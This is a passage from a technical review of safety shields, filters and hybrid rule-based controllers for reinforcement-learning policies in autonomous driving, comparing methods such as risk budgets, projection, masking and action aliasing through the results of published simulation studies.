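*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology (Cano Córdoba, 2025), proves this with a four-state model. One action usually returns the system to where it started but occasionally ends in disaster. However strict the threshold, the probabilities can be set so that the shield always allows this action and a policy that keeps choosing it almost certainly ends in disaster. The threshold used by Bouton and colleagues also applies to one action at a time, so it doesn't support their claim that the method guarantees the chosen probability for the trained policy. A large build-up of risk at this intersection would probably have shown up as collisions under their random policy, which had none.

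One solution is to give the car a risk budget for the whole drive. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) track how much of the permitted probability of a violation remains. With a budget of 0.01, the tailgating car can use about 0.005 in the first second and nearly all of the rest in the next. The shield then makes it drop back, which keeps the probability of a crash over the whole drive just under 1%.

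The budget can also make the shield less restrictive than a threshold. In the earlier example, accelerating has a risk of 0.02 and keeping speed has a risk of 0.005. A policy that accelerates one time in three and otherwise keeps its speed has an average risk of 0.01, so the shield allows it if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows every policy that stays within the limit and no policy that exceeds it.

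### When the car sees the traffic late

Sensing and processing take time, so a shield often receives an outdated picture of the traffic. In the highway scene, the controlled car covers 15 m during a half-second delay, which uses up almost half of the 34 m margin calculated earlier.

Cano Córdoba's thesis extends absolute shields to delays in observing the traffic. The shield receives an old state of the traffic and a record of the actions the controlled car has taken since. From these, it computes every state the traffic could be in now, and it allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. The program first computes the table without a delay, then uses it to compute the table for a delay of one step, and so on. For each traffic state, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of recent actions. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, it has 27 times as many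 entries as the table without a delay.

Cano Córdoba tested these shields in CARLA. In the first scenario, the shielded car and another car approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the other car could accelerate or brake in any way. The model covered distances up to 100 m in steps of 2 m and speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations of distance and speed for the two cars. In the second scenario, pedestrians near a crossing could move 1 m in any direction every half second. The table gives the time needed to compute each shield.

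| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

The shields prevented every collision in the tests. With a longer delay, they braked earlier and for longer, because they had to allow for the worst that the other car could have done during the delay. In a simpler test, where a robot collected treasure on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it, the same caution lowered the robot's average score from 50.1 without a delay to 30.2 with a delay of three steps.

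The CARLA tests used the simulator's standard driving program, modified to drive recklessly, instead of a learned policy. This matters little for an absolute shield, which has to work with any driver. A more serious problem is that the car sometimes reached a state for which the shield had no allowed action, because distances and speeds were rounded in the model. No violation followed, but Cano Córdoba notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined in such cases.

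### Valet parking with a probabilistic shield

The thesis also describes a probabilistic shield for a car that parks itself among pedestrians. A reinforcement-learning policy drove the car along a planned path in the simulator Prescan. The shield could change the throttle and brake commands but not the steering.

Cano Córdoba estimated the probabilities for the car by running a detailed simulation of a real vehicle from many combinations of speed and pedal position and counting the resulting changes in speed. The model pedestrians moved randomly, with children the most erratic and elderly people the least. A pedestrian's speed at one moment did not affect their speed at the next, which is unrealistic but matters less at walking pace.

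The shield compared each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. Suppose the safest action avoids a collision with probability 0.75 and the threshold is 0.6. The shield then allows any action that avoids a collision with probability at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, while a fixed limit would require 0.6. This relative rule always allows at least one action, but it is more lenient when the situation is already dangerous.

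Cano Córdoba compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts to the expected time to collision. The tests used 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds.

| Average | Emergency brake only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |
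| Distance to the parking goal | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | – | 8% |

The shield alone gave the smoothest ride while keeping a similar distance from pedestrians. With both systems on, the emergency brake was active less than half as often, but the car braked more overall and stayed further from its goal. These differences are only suggestive, because jerk varied more between arrangements than between systems. The thesis gives no collision counts for these tests, so they are better evidence of comfort than of safety.

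### Uncertain probabilities and uncertain brakes

A probabilistic shield relies on accurate probabilities, but if an engineer estimates them from a small sample of recorded drives, a dangerous action can look acceptable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each single estimate with a range that contains the true value with high confidence. The program then calculates the risk using the worst values in those ranges.

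In the earlier example, keeping speed leads to a state of risk 0.05 with an estimated probability of 0.1. If the data are also consistent with a probability of 0.25, the worst-case risk is 0.0125, which exceeds the budget of 0.01. The shield then blocks the action unless the policy mixes it with safer ones. If more data narrow the range to 0.08–0.12, the worst-case risk is 0.006 and the car may keep its speed.

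In experiments, shields built this way kept the learning agent safe even though it started without knowing the probabilities, and the agent's reward improved as the sample grew. Shields that relied on single estimates could let the agent exceed the permitted risk. However, the ranges describe only the environment that supplied the data. If the samples come from a simulator whose drivers never cut in, collecting more of them will not help estimate how often real drivers do.

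Sometimes the uncertain quantity is a physical one, such as how well the brakes work. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let a shield measure such quantities while it is in use. Their main example is a train at position x that must stop before a point e. The train may accelerate for the next T seconds only if:

x + v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)² / (2·B) ≤ e

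Here v is the train's speed, A its acceleration and B its braking rate. This has the same structure as the RSS distance behind a stationary car.

In the adaptive version, nobody knows exactly how strongly the train responds to a braking command. The shield starts with cautious limits on the unknown values and tightens them as it measures the train's acceleration, allowing for measurement noise. A similar shield in the highway scene could begin with a guaranteed braking rate of 4 m/s² and a stopping distance of 112.5 m. Once measurements support a rate of at least 5 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 90 m and the car may follow more closely.

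The proof requires that new knowledge can only make the shield more permissive. This holds for a fixed property of the vehicle, but not for a road that becomes slippery during the drive. Feng and colleagues handle gradual changes in a second version, in which the slope of the track varies by a limited amount per metre. A measurement counts for less the further the train has moved since it was taken. Road grip could perhaps be treated the same way, although a patch of ice changes it abruptly.

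### The number of states

Every variable in the model multiplies the number of states. For the highway scene, a grid with gaps up to 200 m in steps of 2 m and two speeds up to 40 m/s in steps of 1 m/s has about 170,000 states. A second vehicle with its own position and speed raises this to about 700 million. Halving every step size would multiply the smaller number by eight.

One way to keep the model small is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield tracked only which side of the car was near a wall, although the policy also used the car's exact position and heading. This shrinks the model less on a highway, where the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles all affect safety.

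Bouton and colleagues instead calculated the risks for the car and the pedestrian separately. A joint model would have had over 23 million states, while the two separate models had about 162,000 and 30,000. The controlled car could then take only actions that both calculations allowed. Cano Córdoba did the same in the car park, with one shield for each nearby pedestrian.

Splitting the model loses the interaction between road users. If the other car is about to stop for the pedestrian, the controlled car may have time to turn, but neither of the separate models includes the other car's response to the pedestrian. The risks also add up, so if each shield permits a risk of 0.001, the total risk from four pedestrians may be as high as 0.004.

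The separate shields may also have no allowed action in common, for example if the car has to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another. Cano Córdoba never saw this happen at parking speeds. Bouton and colleagues let the car brake hard in such a case, which was always safe at their intersection but might not be on a highway with another car close behind.

Feng and colleagues avoid the grid because their shield checks a formula instead of looking up a state, but experts have to write the formula and prove that it is safe. A coarser grid needs no such proof, but it adds rounding errors. The valet-parking model used steps of 2 m, so it treated a pedestrian 2.9 m away as 2 m away and one 3.1 m away as 4 m away.

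## What does a policy learn when a safeguard overrules it?

The safeguards described so far can run during training as well as on the road. When one overrules the policy, the next state and reward result from the action the car executed, not the one the policy proposed. What the policy learns depends on how the safeguard picks the safe action and on whether the proposed or the executed action goes into the training data.

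### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort safeguards by how they deal with an unsafe action:

- Replacement exchanges it for a safe action that need not resemble it, such as a fail-safe manoeuvre or a random choice among the safe actions.
- Projection exchanges it for the nearest safe action.
- Masking removes all unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

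Ford's gap check uses replacement, Wang's barrier functions use projection, and the RSS rules of He and colleagues use masking. Driving researchers have no clear favourite. In the review by Krasowski and colleagues, seven driving papers use replacement, five projection and six masking.

Projection solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖ã − a‖² subject to φ(s, ã) = 1

Here a is the proposed action, ã the executed one and s the state. The safety check φ returns 1 for an action it has verified as safe. This check can come from a driving rule, a reachable set or a shield.

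Suppose the controlled car in the highway scene can accelerate at −6 to +2 m/s², and the highest safe acceleration is currently −1 m/s². The table shows how the car responds to three proposed accelerations, in m/s².

| Method | Proposal: +2 | Proposal: +1 | Proposal: −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | between −6 and −1 | between −6 and −1 | −3 |
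| Projection | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Masking | −1 | −1.25 | −2.25 |

In the last row, the actions form a continuous range, so a program can't delete them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the whole range of proposals to fit the safe range, which changes safe proposals too. Their formula works only if both ranges have the same midpoint, here −2 m/s². The largest usable safe range is therefore −3 to −1 m/s², so the car can no longer brake hard, although hard braking would be safe.

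Masking suits short lists of actions, such as "keep lane" and "change left", because the program has to check every action on the list. These checks are one reason why training with the motorway check of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff took so long. Projection suits continuous commands, because it needs a measure of distance, and there is no obvious distance between "brake" and "change left". Small rounding errors can leave projection's optimisation without a solution, so the car also needs a fallback. Replacement works with both types of action and needs only one safe action.

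Few researchers have compared these methods in traffic. Krasowski and colleagues mention a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control, in which a policy learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. They also discuss Wang's results, in which a policy reached the goal more often with projection than with masking. But the masked policy could choose from only three actions, which may explain the difference.

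### Which action enters the training data?

After each step, the learning program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the policy proposes +2 m/s² and the car brakes at 1 m/s² instead, the program has four options:

- It stores +2 with the reward that followed.
- It stores +2 and subtracts a penalty from the reward.
- It stores −1 with the reward that followed.
- It stores two records, one for +2 with the penalty and one for −1 without it.

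If the program stores the proposed action, the policy learns as though the safeguard were part of the car, and treats "+2" as a command to brake gently. If it stores the executed action, the record correctly describes what braking does but contains nothing about +2, so the value of +2 has to be extrapolated from other actions.

The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the actions they learn from, and a stored action of −1 violates this assumption if the policy would almost never have chosen it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires the proposed action for on-policy algorithms. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action. When a mask removes actions from a list, the two are the same, because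 the car always executes what the policy chose.

### Action aliasing

With projection, the car brakes at 1 m/s² whether the policy proposes accelerating at 1 or 2 m/s², and the policy receives the same reward in both cases. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

Suppose that braking at 3 m/s² would be best and the policy currently proposes +2. Many algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by shifting its proposal slightly in the direction in which the estimated Q-value rises. But the true Q-value is the same for every proposal from −1 to +2, so the estimate gives no direction. The policy can keep proposing +2 while the car keeps braking at only 1 m/s². Random variations in the proposals may eventually reach −3, but only if they are large.

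Projection also tends to keep the vehicle at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that an action on this edge often left few safe actions for the next step, and that hardly any remained after several unsafe proposals in a row.

A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (a − ã)²

With a weight w of 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 points for a proposal of +2, 0.4 for +1, and zero for −1. This pushes the policy towards −1, and from there the ordinary reward can move it to −3. A fixed penalty for every correction would be the same for +2 and +1, so it would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones but not show which unsafe proposal is closer to being safe.

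### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two standard control tasks that don't involve driving. The tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They used PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, deep Q-learning, and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, SAC and TD3. They trained each combination ten times.

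Every safeguarded version avoided all violations, both during and after training. The differences in reward were clearer on the quadrotor. The table shows results after training for three of the algorithms, when the program had stored the proposed action without a penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action, and masking has no comparable percentage.

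| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.19 / 12% |
| Projection | −0.31 / 47% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 / 26% |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement earned the most reward on average across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues call it the best approach for these tasks. But the ranking depends on the algorithm. Projection did best with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3. Discrete PPO did slightly better without a safeguard, and had no violations in the final test.

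What the program stored mattered at least as much as the method. These are the quadrotor results for random replacement:

| Stored action | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Proposed, with penalty | −0.28 / 10% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.15 / 5% |
| Executed | −0.43 / 86% | −0.42 / 82% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.15 / 5% |

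When PPO learned from the executed actions, the safeguard intervened more than 80% of the time, so random replacement actions controlled most of the flight. TD3 and SAC, which are off-policy, did not have this problem. The penalty helped PPO but made little difference to the other two. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

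They expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often check safety with simplified models of similar size. Some of the results may not carry over to driving, though. Random replacement would be unpleasant in a car, which might brake at 1 m/s² in one step and at 6 m/s² in the next. In both tasks, the safe states also surround the balanced position the policy is trying to reach, so staying safe also helps the policy earn reward. A car merging into dense traffic must instead move towards the limits of what is safe.

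### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues studied two places for the projection. It can be part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or it can be the last layer of the policy network, so that training accounts for how changing the proposed action changes the executed one.

In the highway example, the projection is Φ(u) = min(u, −1), where u is the proposed acceleration. If the projection is part of the network, the learning signal for each network weight θ contains the product

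Φ′(u) · du/dθ

For any proposal above −1, the executed action stays at −1, so Φ′(u) is zero, the product is zero, and the network learns nothing from the reward at that step. If the projection is part of the environment, the signal disappears only when the estimated Q-value is exactly flat between −1 and +2. Errors in real estimates leave some slope, which may by chance move the policy in a useful direction.

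Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same best achievable reward. They also prove that both designs produce identical updates at every step for some algorithms with random action choice. Their experiments with A2C, one of these algorithms, confirmed this.

The designs performed differently with TD3, which produces a single exact action for each state. Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 on the pendulum, the quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and the energy management of a building, with seven training runs each. Without any remedy for aliasing, the environment design was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the projection inside the network never converged to a good policy.

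They then added remedies. The environment design received the penalty that grows with the correction. For the network design, they tried two alternatives:

- An extra training term for the distance between the proposed and the executed action. It moves unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range but no further.
- A second network that predicts all future corrections. It can move proposals well inside the safe range, because an action at the edge may lead to more corrections later.

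With the better of these two, the network design matched or beat the environment design on all four tasks, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

The navigation task is the closest to driving, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The simple distance term worked better than the second network in this task. With A2C, every remedy slightly lowered the reward, because the policy was already good and the penalty discouraged it from going near the obstacles. A similar penalty might make a car less likely to use a tight but safe gap.

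### Reducing interventions

Many safeguards intervene by braking hard, so frequent interventions can make the ride rough even if each one is safe. A fixed penalty for each intervention is a simple way to discourage them, but hard to tune. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several values on a simulated robot. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed much worse.

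In Wang's SUMO experiments, by contrast, a penalty for corrections won back most of the success rate that the safety filter had cost.

Thumm and colleagues propose checking further ahead instead. In their system, each of the policy's actions lasts several time steps, and the safeguard makes sure at every step that a fail-safe manoeuvre is still possible. An additional check tests the whole action in advance. If the action might trigger the fail-safe manoeuvre before the action ends, the program looks for another action, either by trying random ones or by moving the robot's target to a nearby point the robot can reach safely.

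In the highway scene, suppose the policy chooses an acceleration every two seconds and proposes to keep speed. If the leader starts to brake fully, the ordinary safeguard lets the car continue for 0.8 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The additional check rejects the proposal at once, because if the car kept its speed for the full two seconds, it would stop only after 60 + 75 = 135 m, while the leader could stop at 109 m. The check would accept braking at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, because the car could then still stop within about 107 m.

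Thumm and colleagues report high rewards, no safety violations and few fail-safe interventions on simulated robots and in a task where a robot works beside a person. However, the additional check also changes actions that would not have led to a fail-safe manoeuvre, for instance when the car ahead doesn't brake after all. The safeguard may therefore overrule the policy more often, even though it makes the car brake hard less often.

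### Adding a safeguard after training

A designer can also train the policy without the safeguard and add it only when the car goes into use. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a shield keeps the system safe but may force it into safe actions that serve its task badly, because the policy never learned to plan around them.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a safeguard to an already trained Q-learning policy in highway-env. The car has a safety budget for the whole drive, and getting close to other vehicles uses it up. At each step, the safeguard divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps to set the highest risk allowed for the next action. It lowers this limit in dense or quickly changing traffic. If the policy's proposed action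 exceeds the limit, the car takes the action with the lowest predicted risk instead.

| Task | Collision rate without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |

These figures need caution because the tables of detailed results may contain an error. The same digits recur in measures that should be unrelated. For merging without the safeguard, a collision rate of 0.1992 appears with a minimum distance of 19.92, and a rate of 0.0254 with a distance of 25.41.

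Tomashevskiy reports neither the reward nor the number of interventions, so how much reward the added safety sacrifices is unknown. The paper gives a theoretical limit on the lost reward, η · Δ / (1 − γ), where η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step and Δ is the most reward that one intervention can lose. If η is 5%, Δ is 1 point and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.5 points. But the proof includes only the reward lost at the moment of the intervention, and one blocked lane change can leave the car behind a lorry for several minutes.

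The experiment also included no policy trained with the safeguard on, so it can't show whether that works better than adding the safeguard after training. The motorway study by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff compares the two more directly. In that study, policies trained with the safeguard had no clear advantage over the others when all were tested with it on.

A safeguard can still help during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one on small tasks unrelated to driving. In one task, an agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. The agent with a shield earned high rewards early and seldom fell in, while the agent without one learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents. In another task, an opponent chased the agent, and only the shielded agent learned to do well. Yan and colleagues report almost no collisions while training with their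 safeguard on simulated merging and exiting manoeuvres. Avoiding crashes during training matters most when the policy is trained in a real vehicle, because a crash in a simulator wastes only computing time.

### Does the policy come to depend on its safeguard?

*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that a policy may grow dependent on its filter and perform badly without it. Action aliasing is one way this can happen. If the filter has always turned +2 into −1, the reward has not taught the policy to stop proposing +2, so without the filter the car accelerates towards the leader. Masking causes a similar problem in a Q-learning policy. If the mask always blocks an action in some situation, the policy never tries it there, and its estimate of that action's Q-value may be far too high.

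The quadrotor policies that needed help in more than 80% of steps fit this description, although Krasowski and colleagues did not test them with the safeguard off. Sharifi and colleagues ran that test for driving and found that, with the rules off, the policy trained with the rules crashed less often than the one trained without them. Using a safeguard therefore does not always make a policy dependent on it, but some training set-ups carry that risk. The quadrotor results suggest that PPO is less prone to dependence when the program stores the proposed action with a penalty.

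*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter eventually performs as well as any policy that respects the safety limits. The proof covers the policy and the filter together, so it doesn't show that the policy is safe without the filter. The proof also requires the filter to prevent every violation while restricting the policy as little as possible. Many driving safeguards don't meet this requirement. For example, the intersection check made the car wait for vehicles that had to give way.

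A policy's dependence on a filter does no harm as long as the same filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, treats adaptation to the filter as an advantage. It pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoids unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter and leaves safety out of the task reward.

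However, engineers may change a car's safeguard, for example to assume weaker brakes in winter or to correct a rule in a software update. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program first updated the shield after about 1,000 training episodes. The reward dropped, then recovered as the policy adapted. A policy already on the road could not adapt unless it kept learning, so engineers may need to retrain it before they release a new safeguard.

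Dependence on the safeguard also matters when the sensors miss a vehicle and the safeguard therefore doesn't intervene. A policy that relied on corrections is then more dangerous than one that learned to brake by itself, provided that the policy has other information about the vehicle. Engineers can measure this difference in simulation by switching off the safeguard after training, as Sharifi and colleagues did.

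## Can a rule-based driver share control with a learned one on real roads?

Most of the safeguards described so far mainly block or correct an action. If no safe action remains, the car brakes in its lane or performs another short fail-safe manoeuvre. A second approach gives the car a complete rule-based driver as well as a learned one. When the learned driver is unreliable, the rule-based one can take over and continue to the destination.

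The two drivers can take turns, or each can handle part of the task, such as steering or speed. Developers have tried some of these designs on real roads, but most of the figures come from simulation.

### A learned accelerator and a rule-based brake

In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) ran two controllers in parallel at an intersection in the CARLA simulator. The controlled car had to turn left across the path of one oncoming car, which had priority and did not yield. A neural network operated only the accelerator, while conventional controllers steered the car along a planned route and operated the brake.

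A written rule decided at every step whether the network stayed in control:

1. For each car, the program divides the distance to the point where the two paths cross by the car's current speed.
2. If the controlled car would arrive earlier by more than a set threshold, it may go first and the network stays in control.
3. Otherwise, the program calculates the car's braking distance from its current speed. The brake takes over when the car has only that distance left before the stopping point.

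At 25 km/h, the speed limit in the test, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 4.8 m, so the network can keep control until quite late.

The network learned with PPO and lost 25 points for every step in which the brake took over. It earned reward for speed, staying close to the route and accelerating gently. Aksjonov and Kyrki describe three runs with the trained network. In one, the car turned ahead of the oncoming car. In the other two, it let the oncoming car pass, once without stopping. The safety brake did not activate in any of the three runs.

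Aksjonov and Kyrki also trained a network without the 25-point penalty. This network did trigger the brake while giving way, which stopped the car and made the ride rougher. The comparison supports using the penalty, but a handful of runs with one other car isn't enough to estimate a collision rate. They call the work a proof of concept and note that it depends on an accurate safety controller and switching rule.

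### A planner for the path and a network for the speed

Gupta and Klusch's *HyLEAR* uses both drivers all the time. A planner chooses the path and steering angle, and a network chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep the current speed.

The planner first generates three paths. One uses ordinary road penalties, another lowers the penalty for driving on an empty pavement, and the last also treats predicted pedestrian positions as obstacles. A rulebook like that of Censi and colleagues then picks one path. Its four rules, from most to least important, are to stay off the pavement, keep passengers' perceived risk low, change lanes as little as possible, and take the shortest path. The car may use the pavement only if no path on the road has an acceptable risk.

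During training, a second planner looks several steps ahead and recommends a speed action. The car follows the recommendation with 80% probability and otherwise tries one of the other two actions. The network learns from these drives and then replaces the speed planner, which is slow to run.

Gupta and Klusch tested the system in CARLA on 12 types of dangerous scene, nine of which they had also used in training. Most of the 12 were based on a German study of accidents with pedestrians. In HyLEAP, an earlier system, a network helps a planner rather than the other way round. Every method in the table had a path planner, but only HyLEAR had the one described above.

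| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for speed | 21.4% | 9.2% | 60 ms |
| Slow planner for speed | 21.0% | 6.1% | 260 ms |
| HyLEAP | 19.3% | 7.4% | 216 ms |
| HyLEAR | 19.9% | 8.5% | 72 ms |

Gupta and Klusch rank HyLEAR as the safest because it kept crashes below 5% and near misses below 10% in five of the 12 types of scene, compared with four for HyLEAP. But on average HyLEAP crashed slightly less often, and the slow planner had the fewest near misses. HyLEAR has a clearer advantage in speed, since it decides three times as fast as HyLEAP.

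The crash rates are high partly because of the scenes, including one type in which the car could not have stopped in time. HyLEAR also had the best comfort score, 1.064, but that score is hard to trust. A network that always accelerated crashed most often but still came second, with 1.010, because its constant acceleration produced no jerk.

The rulebook clearly helped in one scene, where parked cars had narrowed the street. Every method drove onto an empty pavement to avoid an oncoming car. The purely learned drivers then stayed partly on the pavement until they reached the goal, while HyLEAR returned to the road.

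### Learned manoeuvres and an engineered pilot

In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) describe SAD-RL, a system that chooses manoeuvres from the same three lane and four speed options as the Ford policy. An engineered pilot turns each choice into a trajectory, and a safeguard stops actions that are likely to end in a collision or off the road.

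The researchers built three types of dangerous motorway scenario, inspired by UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. In the first, the car ahead brakes. In the second, a car cuts in and then brakes. In the third, the car ahead changes lane and reveals another car braking hard. Each type had 1,000 scenarios for training and 200 for testing. The researchers also used 300 highD recordings for training and 50 for testing. The table shows how often the car reached its goal.

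| Driver | Recorded traffic | Leader brakes | Cut-in | Hidden braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps speed and lane | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random manoeuvres | 64% | 53% | 46% | 24.5% |
| Trained on recordings only | 88% | 52% | 61.5% | 16% |
| Trained on recordings and dangerous scenarios | 82% | 94.5% | 69.5% | 75% |

Training on dangerous scenarios clearly helped, but the best all-round policy still failed in 30.5% of the cut-ins. Failures included stopping, leaving the road and running out of time as well as crashing, but these results are still too weak to support the paper's claim of safe behaviour in challenging situations.

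The pilot also limits what the policy can do. Abdelhamid and colleagues left out scenarios that required a lane change with less than 6.5 seconds to decide, because the pilot could not complete the manoeuvre in time. In the highway scene, the gap shrinks by more than 32 m in 6.5 seconds.

For comparison, the researchers let a policy control steering and acceleration directly, without the pilot or the safeguard for lane changes. It trained for a million steps on a single scenario and never reached the goal. By the end it was leaving the road almost every time. The pilot therefore seems to make learning much easier, but because this policy also lacked the safeguard, the test doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the pilot alone.

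In recorded traffic, a car that only held its speed and stayed in its lane succeeded in 46 of 50 drives, compared with 41 for the best all-round policy. The difference is only five drives, but it is a reason to keep a simple driver in control during ordinary traffic and use the learned one only where it helps.

### When the learned driver may take over

In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed letting a learned policy intervene only when the rule-based driver seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They wanted to benefit reliably from a policy that has not finished training.

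The difficult part is estimating that confidence. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, let ten neural networks vote. Their controlled car had to turn left at a T-junction in CARLA that had no traffic lights. It decided as follows:

1. A rule-based planner generates seven possible trajectories of up to six seconds. It discards those that would hit another vehicle if that vehicle kept going straight at a steady speed, and picks the one with the lowest cost. If none remains, it brakes.
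2. Each network estimates the Q-values of the planner's choice and of the alternatives. The alternative that most networks rate above the planner's choice becomes the learned proposal.
3. The car follows the learned proposal if it has the higher average Q-value, if its share of the votes is above a threshold, and if the networks have trained on both actions often enough in similar situations. Otherwise, the car follows the planner.

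The networks start with different random weights, and each record of driving has an 80% chance of entering a given network's training data. Their estimates converge where there is enough data and tend to differ in unfamiliar situations.

The average alone would not be enough, because a single network can swing it. Suppose the planner in the highway scene chooses to stay behind the leader and the learned policy proposes overtaking. Nine networks rate overtaking 0.02 lower than following, and the tenth rates it 0.5 higher. The average difference is 0.032 in favour of overtaking, but only one of the ten networks rates overtaking higher, so the car stays behind.

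Zhou and colleagues also changed the usual training rule. Each network learns towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, π_rule(s′))

where π_rule is the rule-based planner. The Q-value therefore estimates what happens if the car takes one learned action and then hands control back. This fits a car that may switch at any moment, and Zhou and colleagues chose it to make training more stable.

In tests of 1,000 turns at each of several stages of training, the combined driver's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% over about 300,000 frames of driving data. A learned policy without the planner did worse than the planner until it had trained for about 120,000 steps. The combined driver did better than the planner at every stage tested. Raising the vote threshold made the car use the learned policy less often and brought its results closer to the planner's.

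Zhou and colleagues say that the method guarantees a better result than the planner's. This holds only as far as the Q-values are correct, and three sample situations show how hard it is to know when they are:

| Times trained on this situation | Variance between the networks |
|---|---|
| 431 | 0.005 |
| 38 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.017 |

The networks disagreed only slightly more about a situation they had never seen than about one they had trained on 38 times. The training count separates the two much better. But the program treats situations as similar if each measurement falls in the same tenth of its range. If gaps range from 0 to 200 m, training at 79 m also counts as experience at 61 m, where the car has 18 m less to stop.

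A better result also may not be safer, because the reward is 1 for a completed turn and 0 for either a collision or getting stuck. With γ at 0.995 and ten decisions per second, a turn that is certain to succeed after ten seconds has a Q-value of 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A turn that succeeds after five seconds but ends in a crash one time in five has a Q-value of 0.8 × 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.62. The networks would vote for the second turn if their estimates were exact. The success rate also doesn't distinguish collisions from harmless waits, so the 5.2% of failures at the end of training could be either.

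### Road tests and a production car

Cao and Diange Yang, who both worked on the voting method at Tsinghua University, tested a related method on real roads. They described it in "Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). According to the broadcaster CGTN (2023), the car keeps learning from the data it collects while driving. Cao said that simulations and road tests had shown steady improvement as mileage and data increased, and Yang said that vehicles at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing had used the technology.

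These statements come from the developers. They show that the method has run in real vehicles, but not how often the learned policy was in control or whether it reduced collisions. The 94.8% from the T-junction doesn't establish either point, because it was measured in a simulator with a different version of the method.

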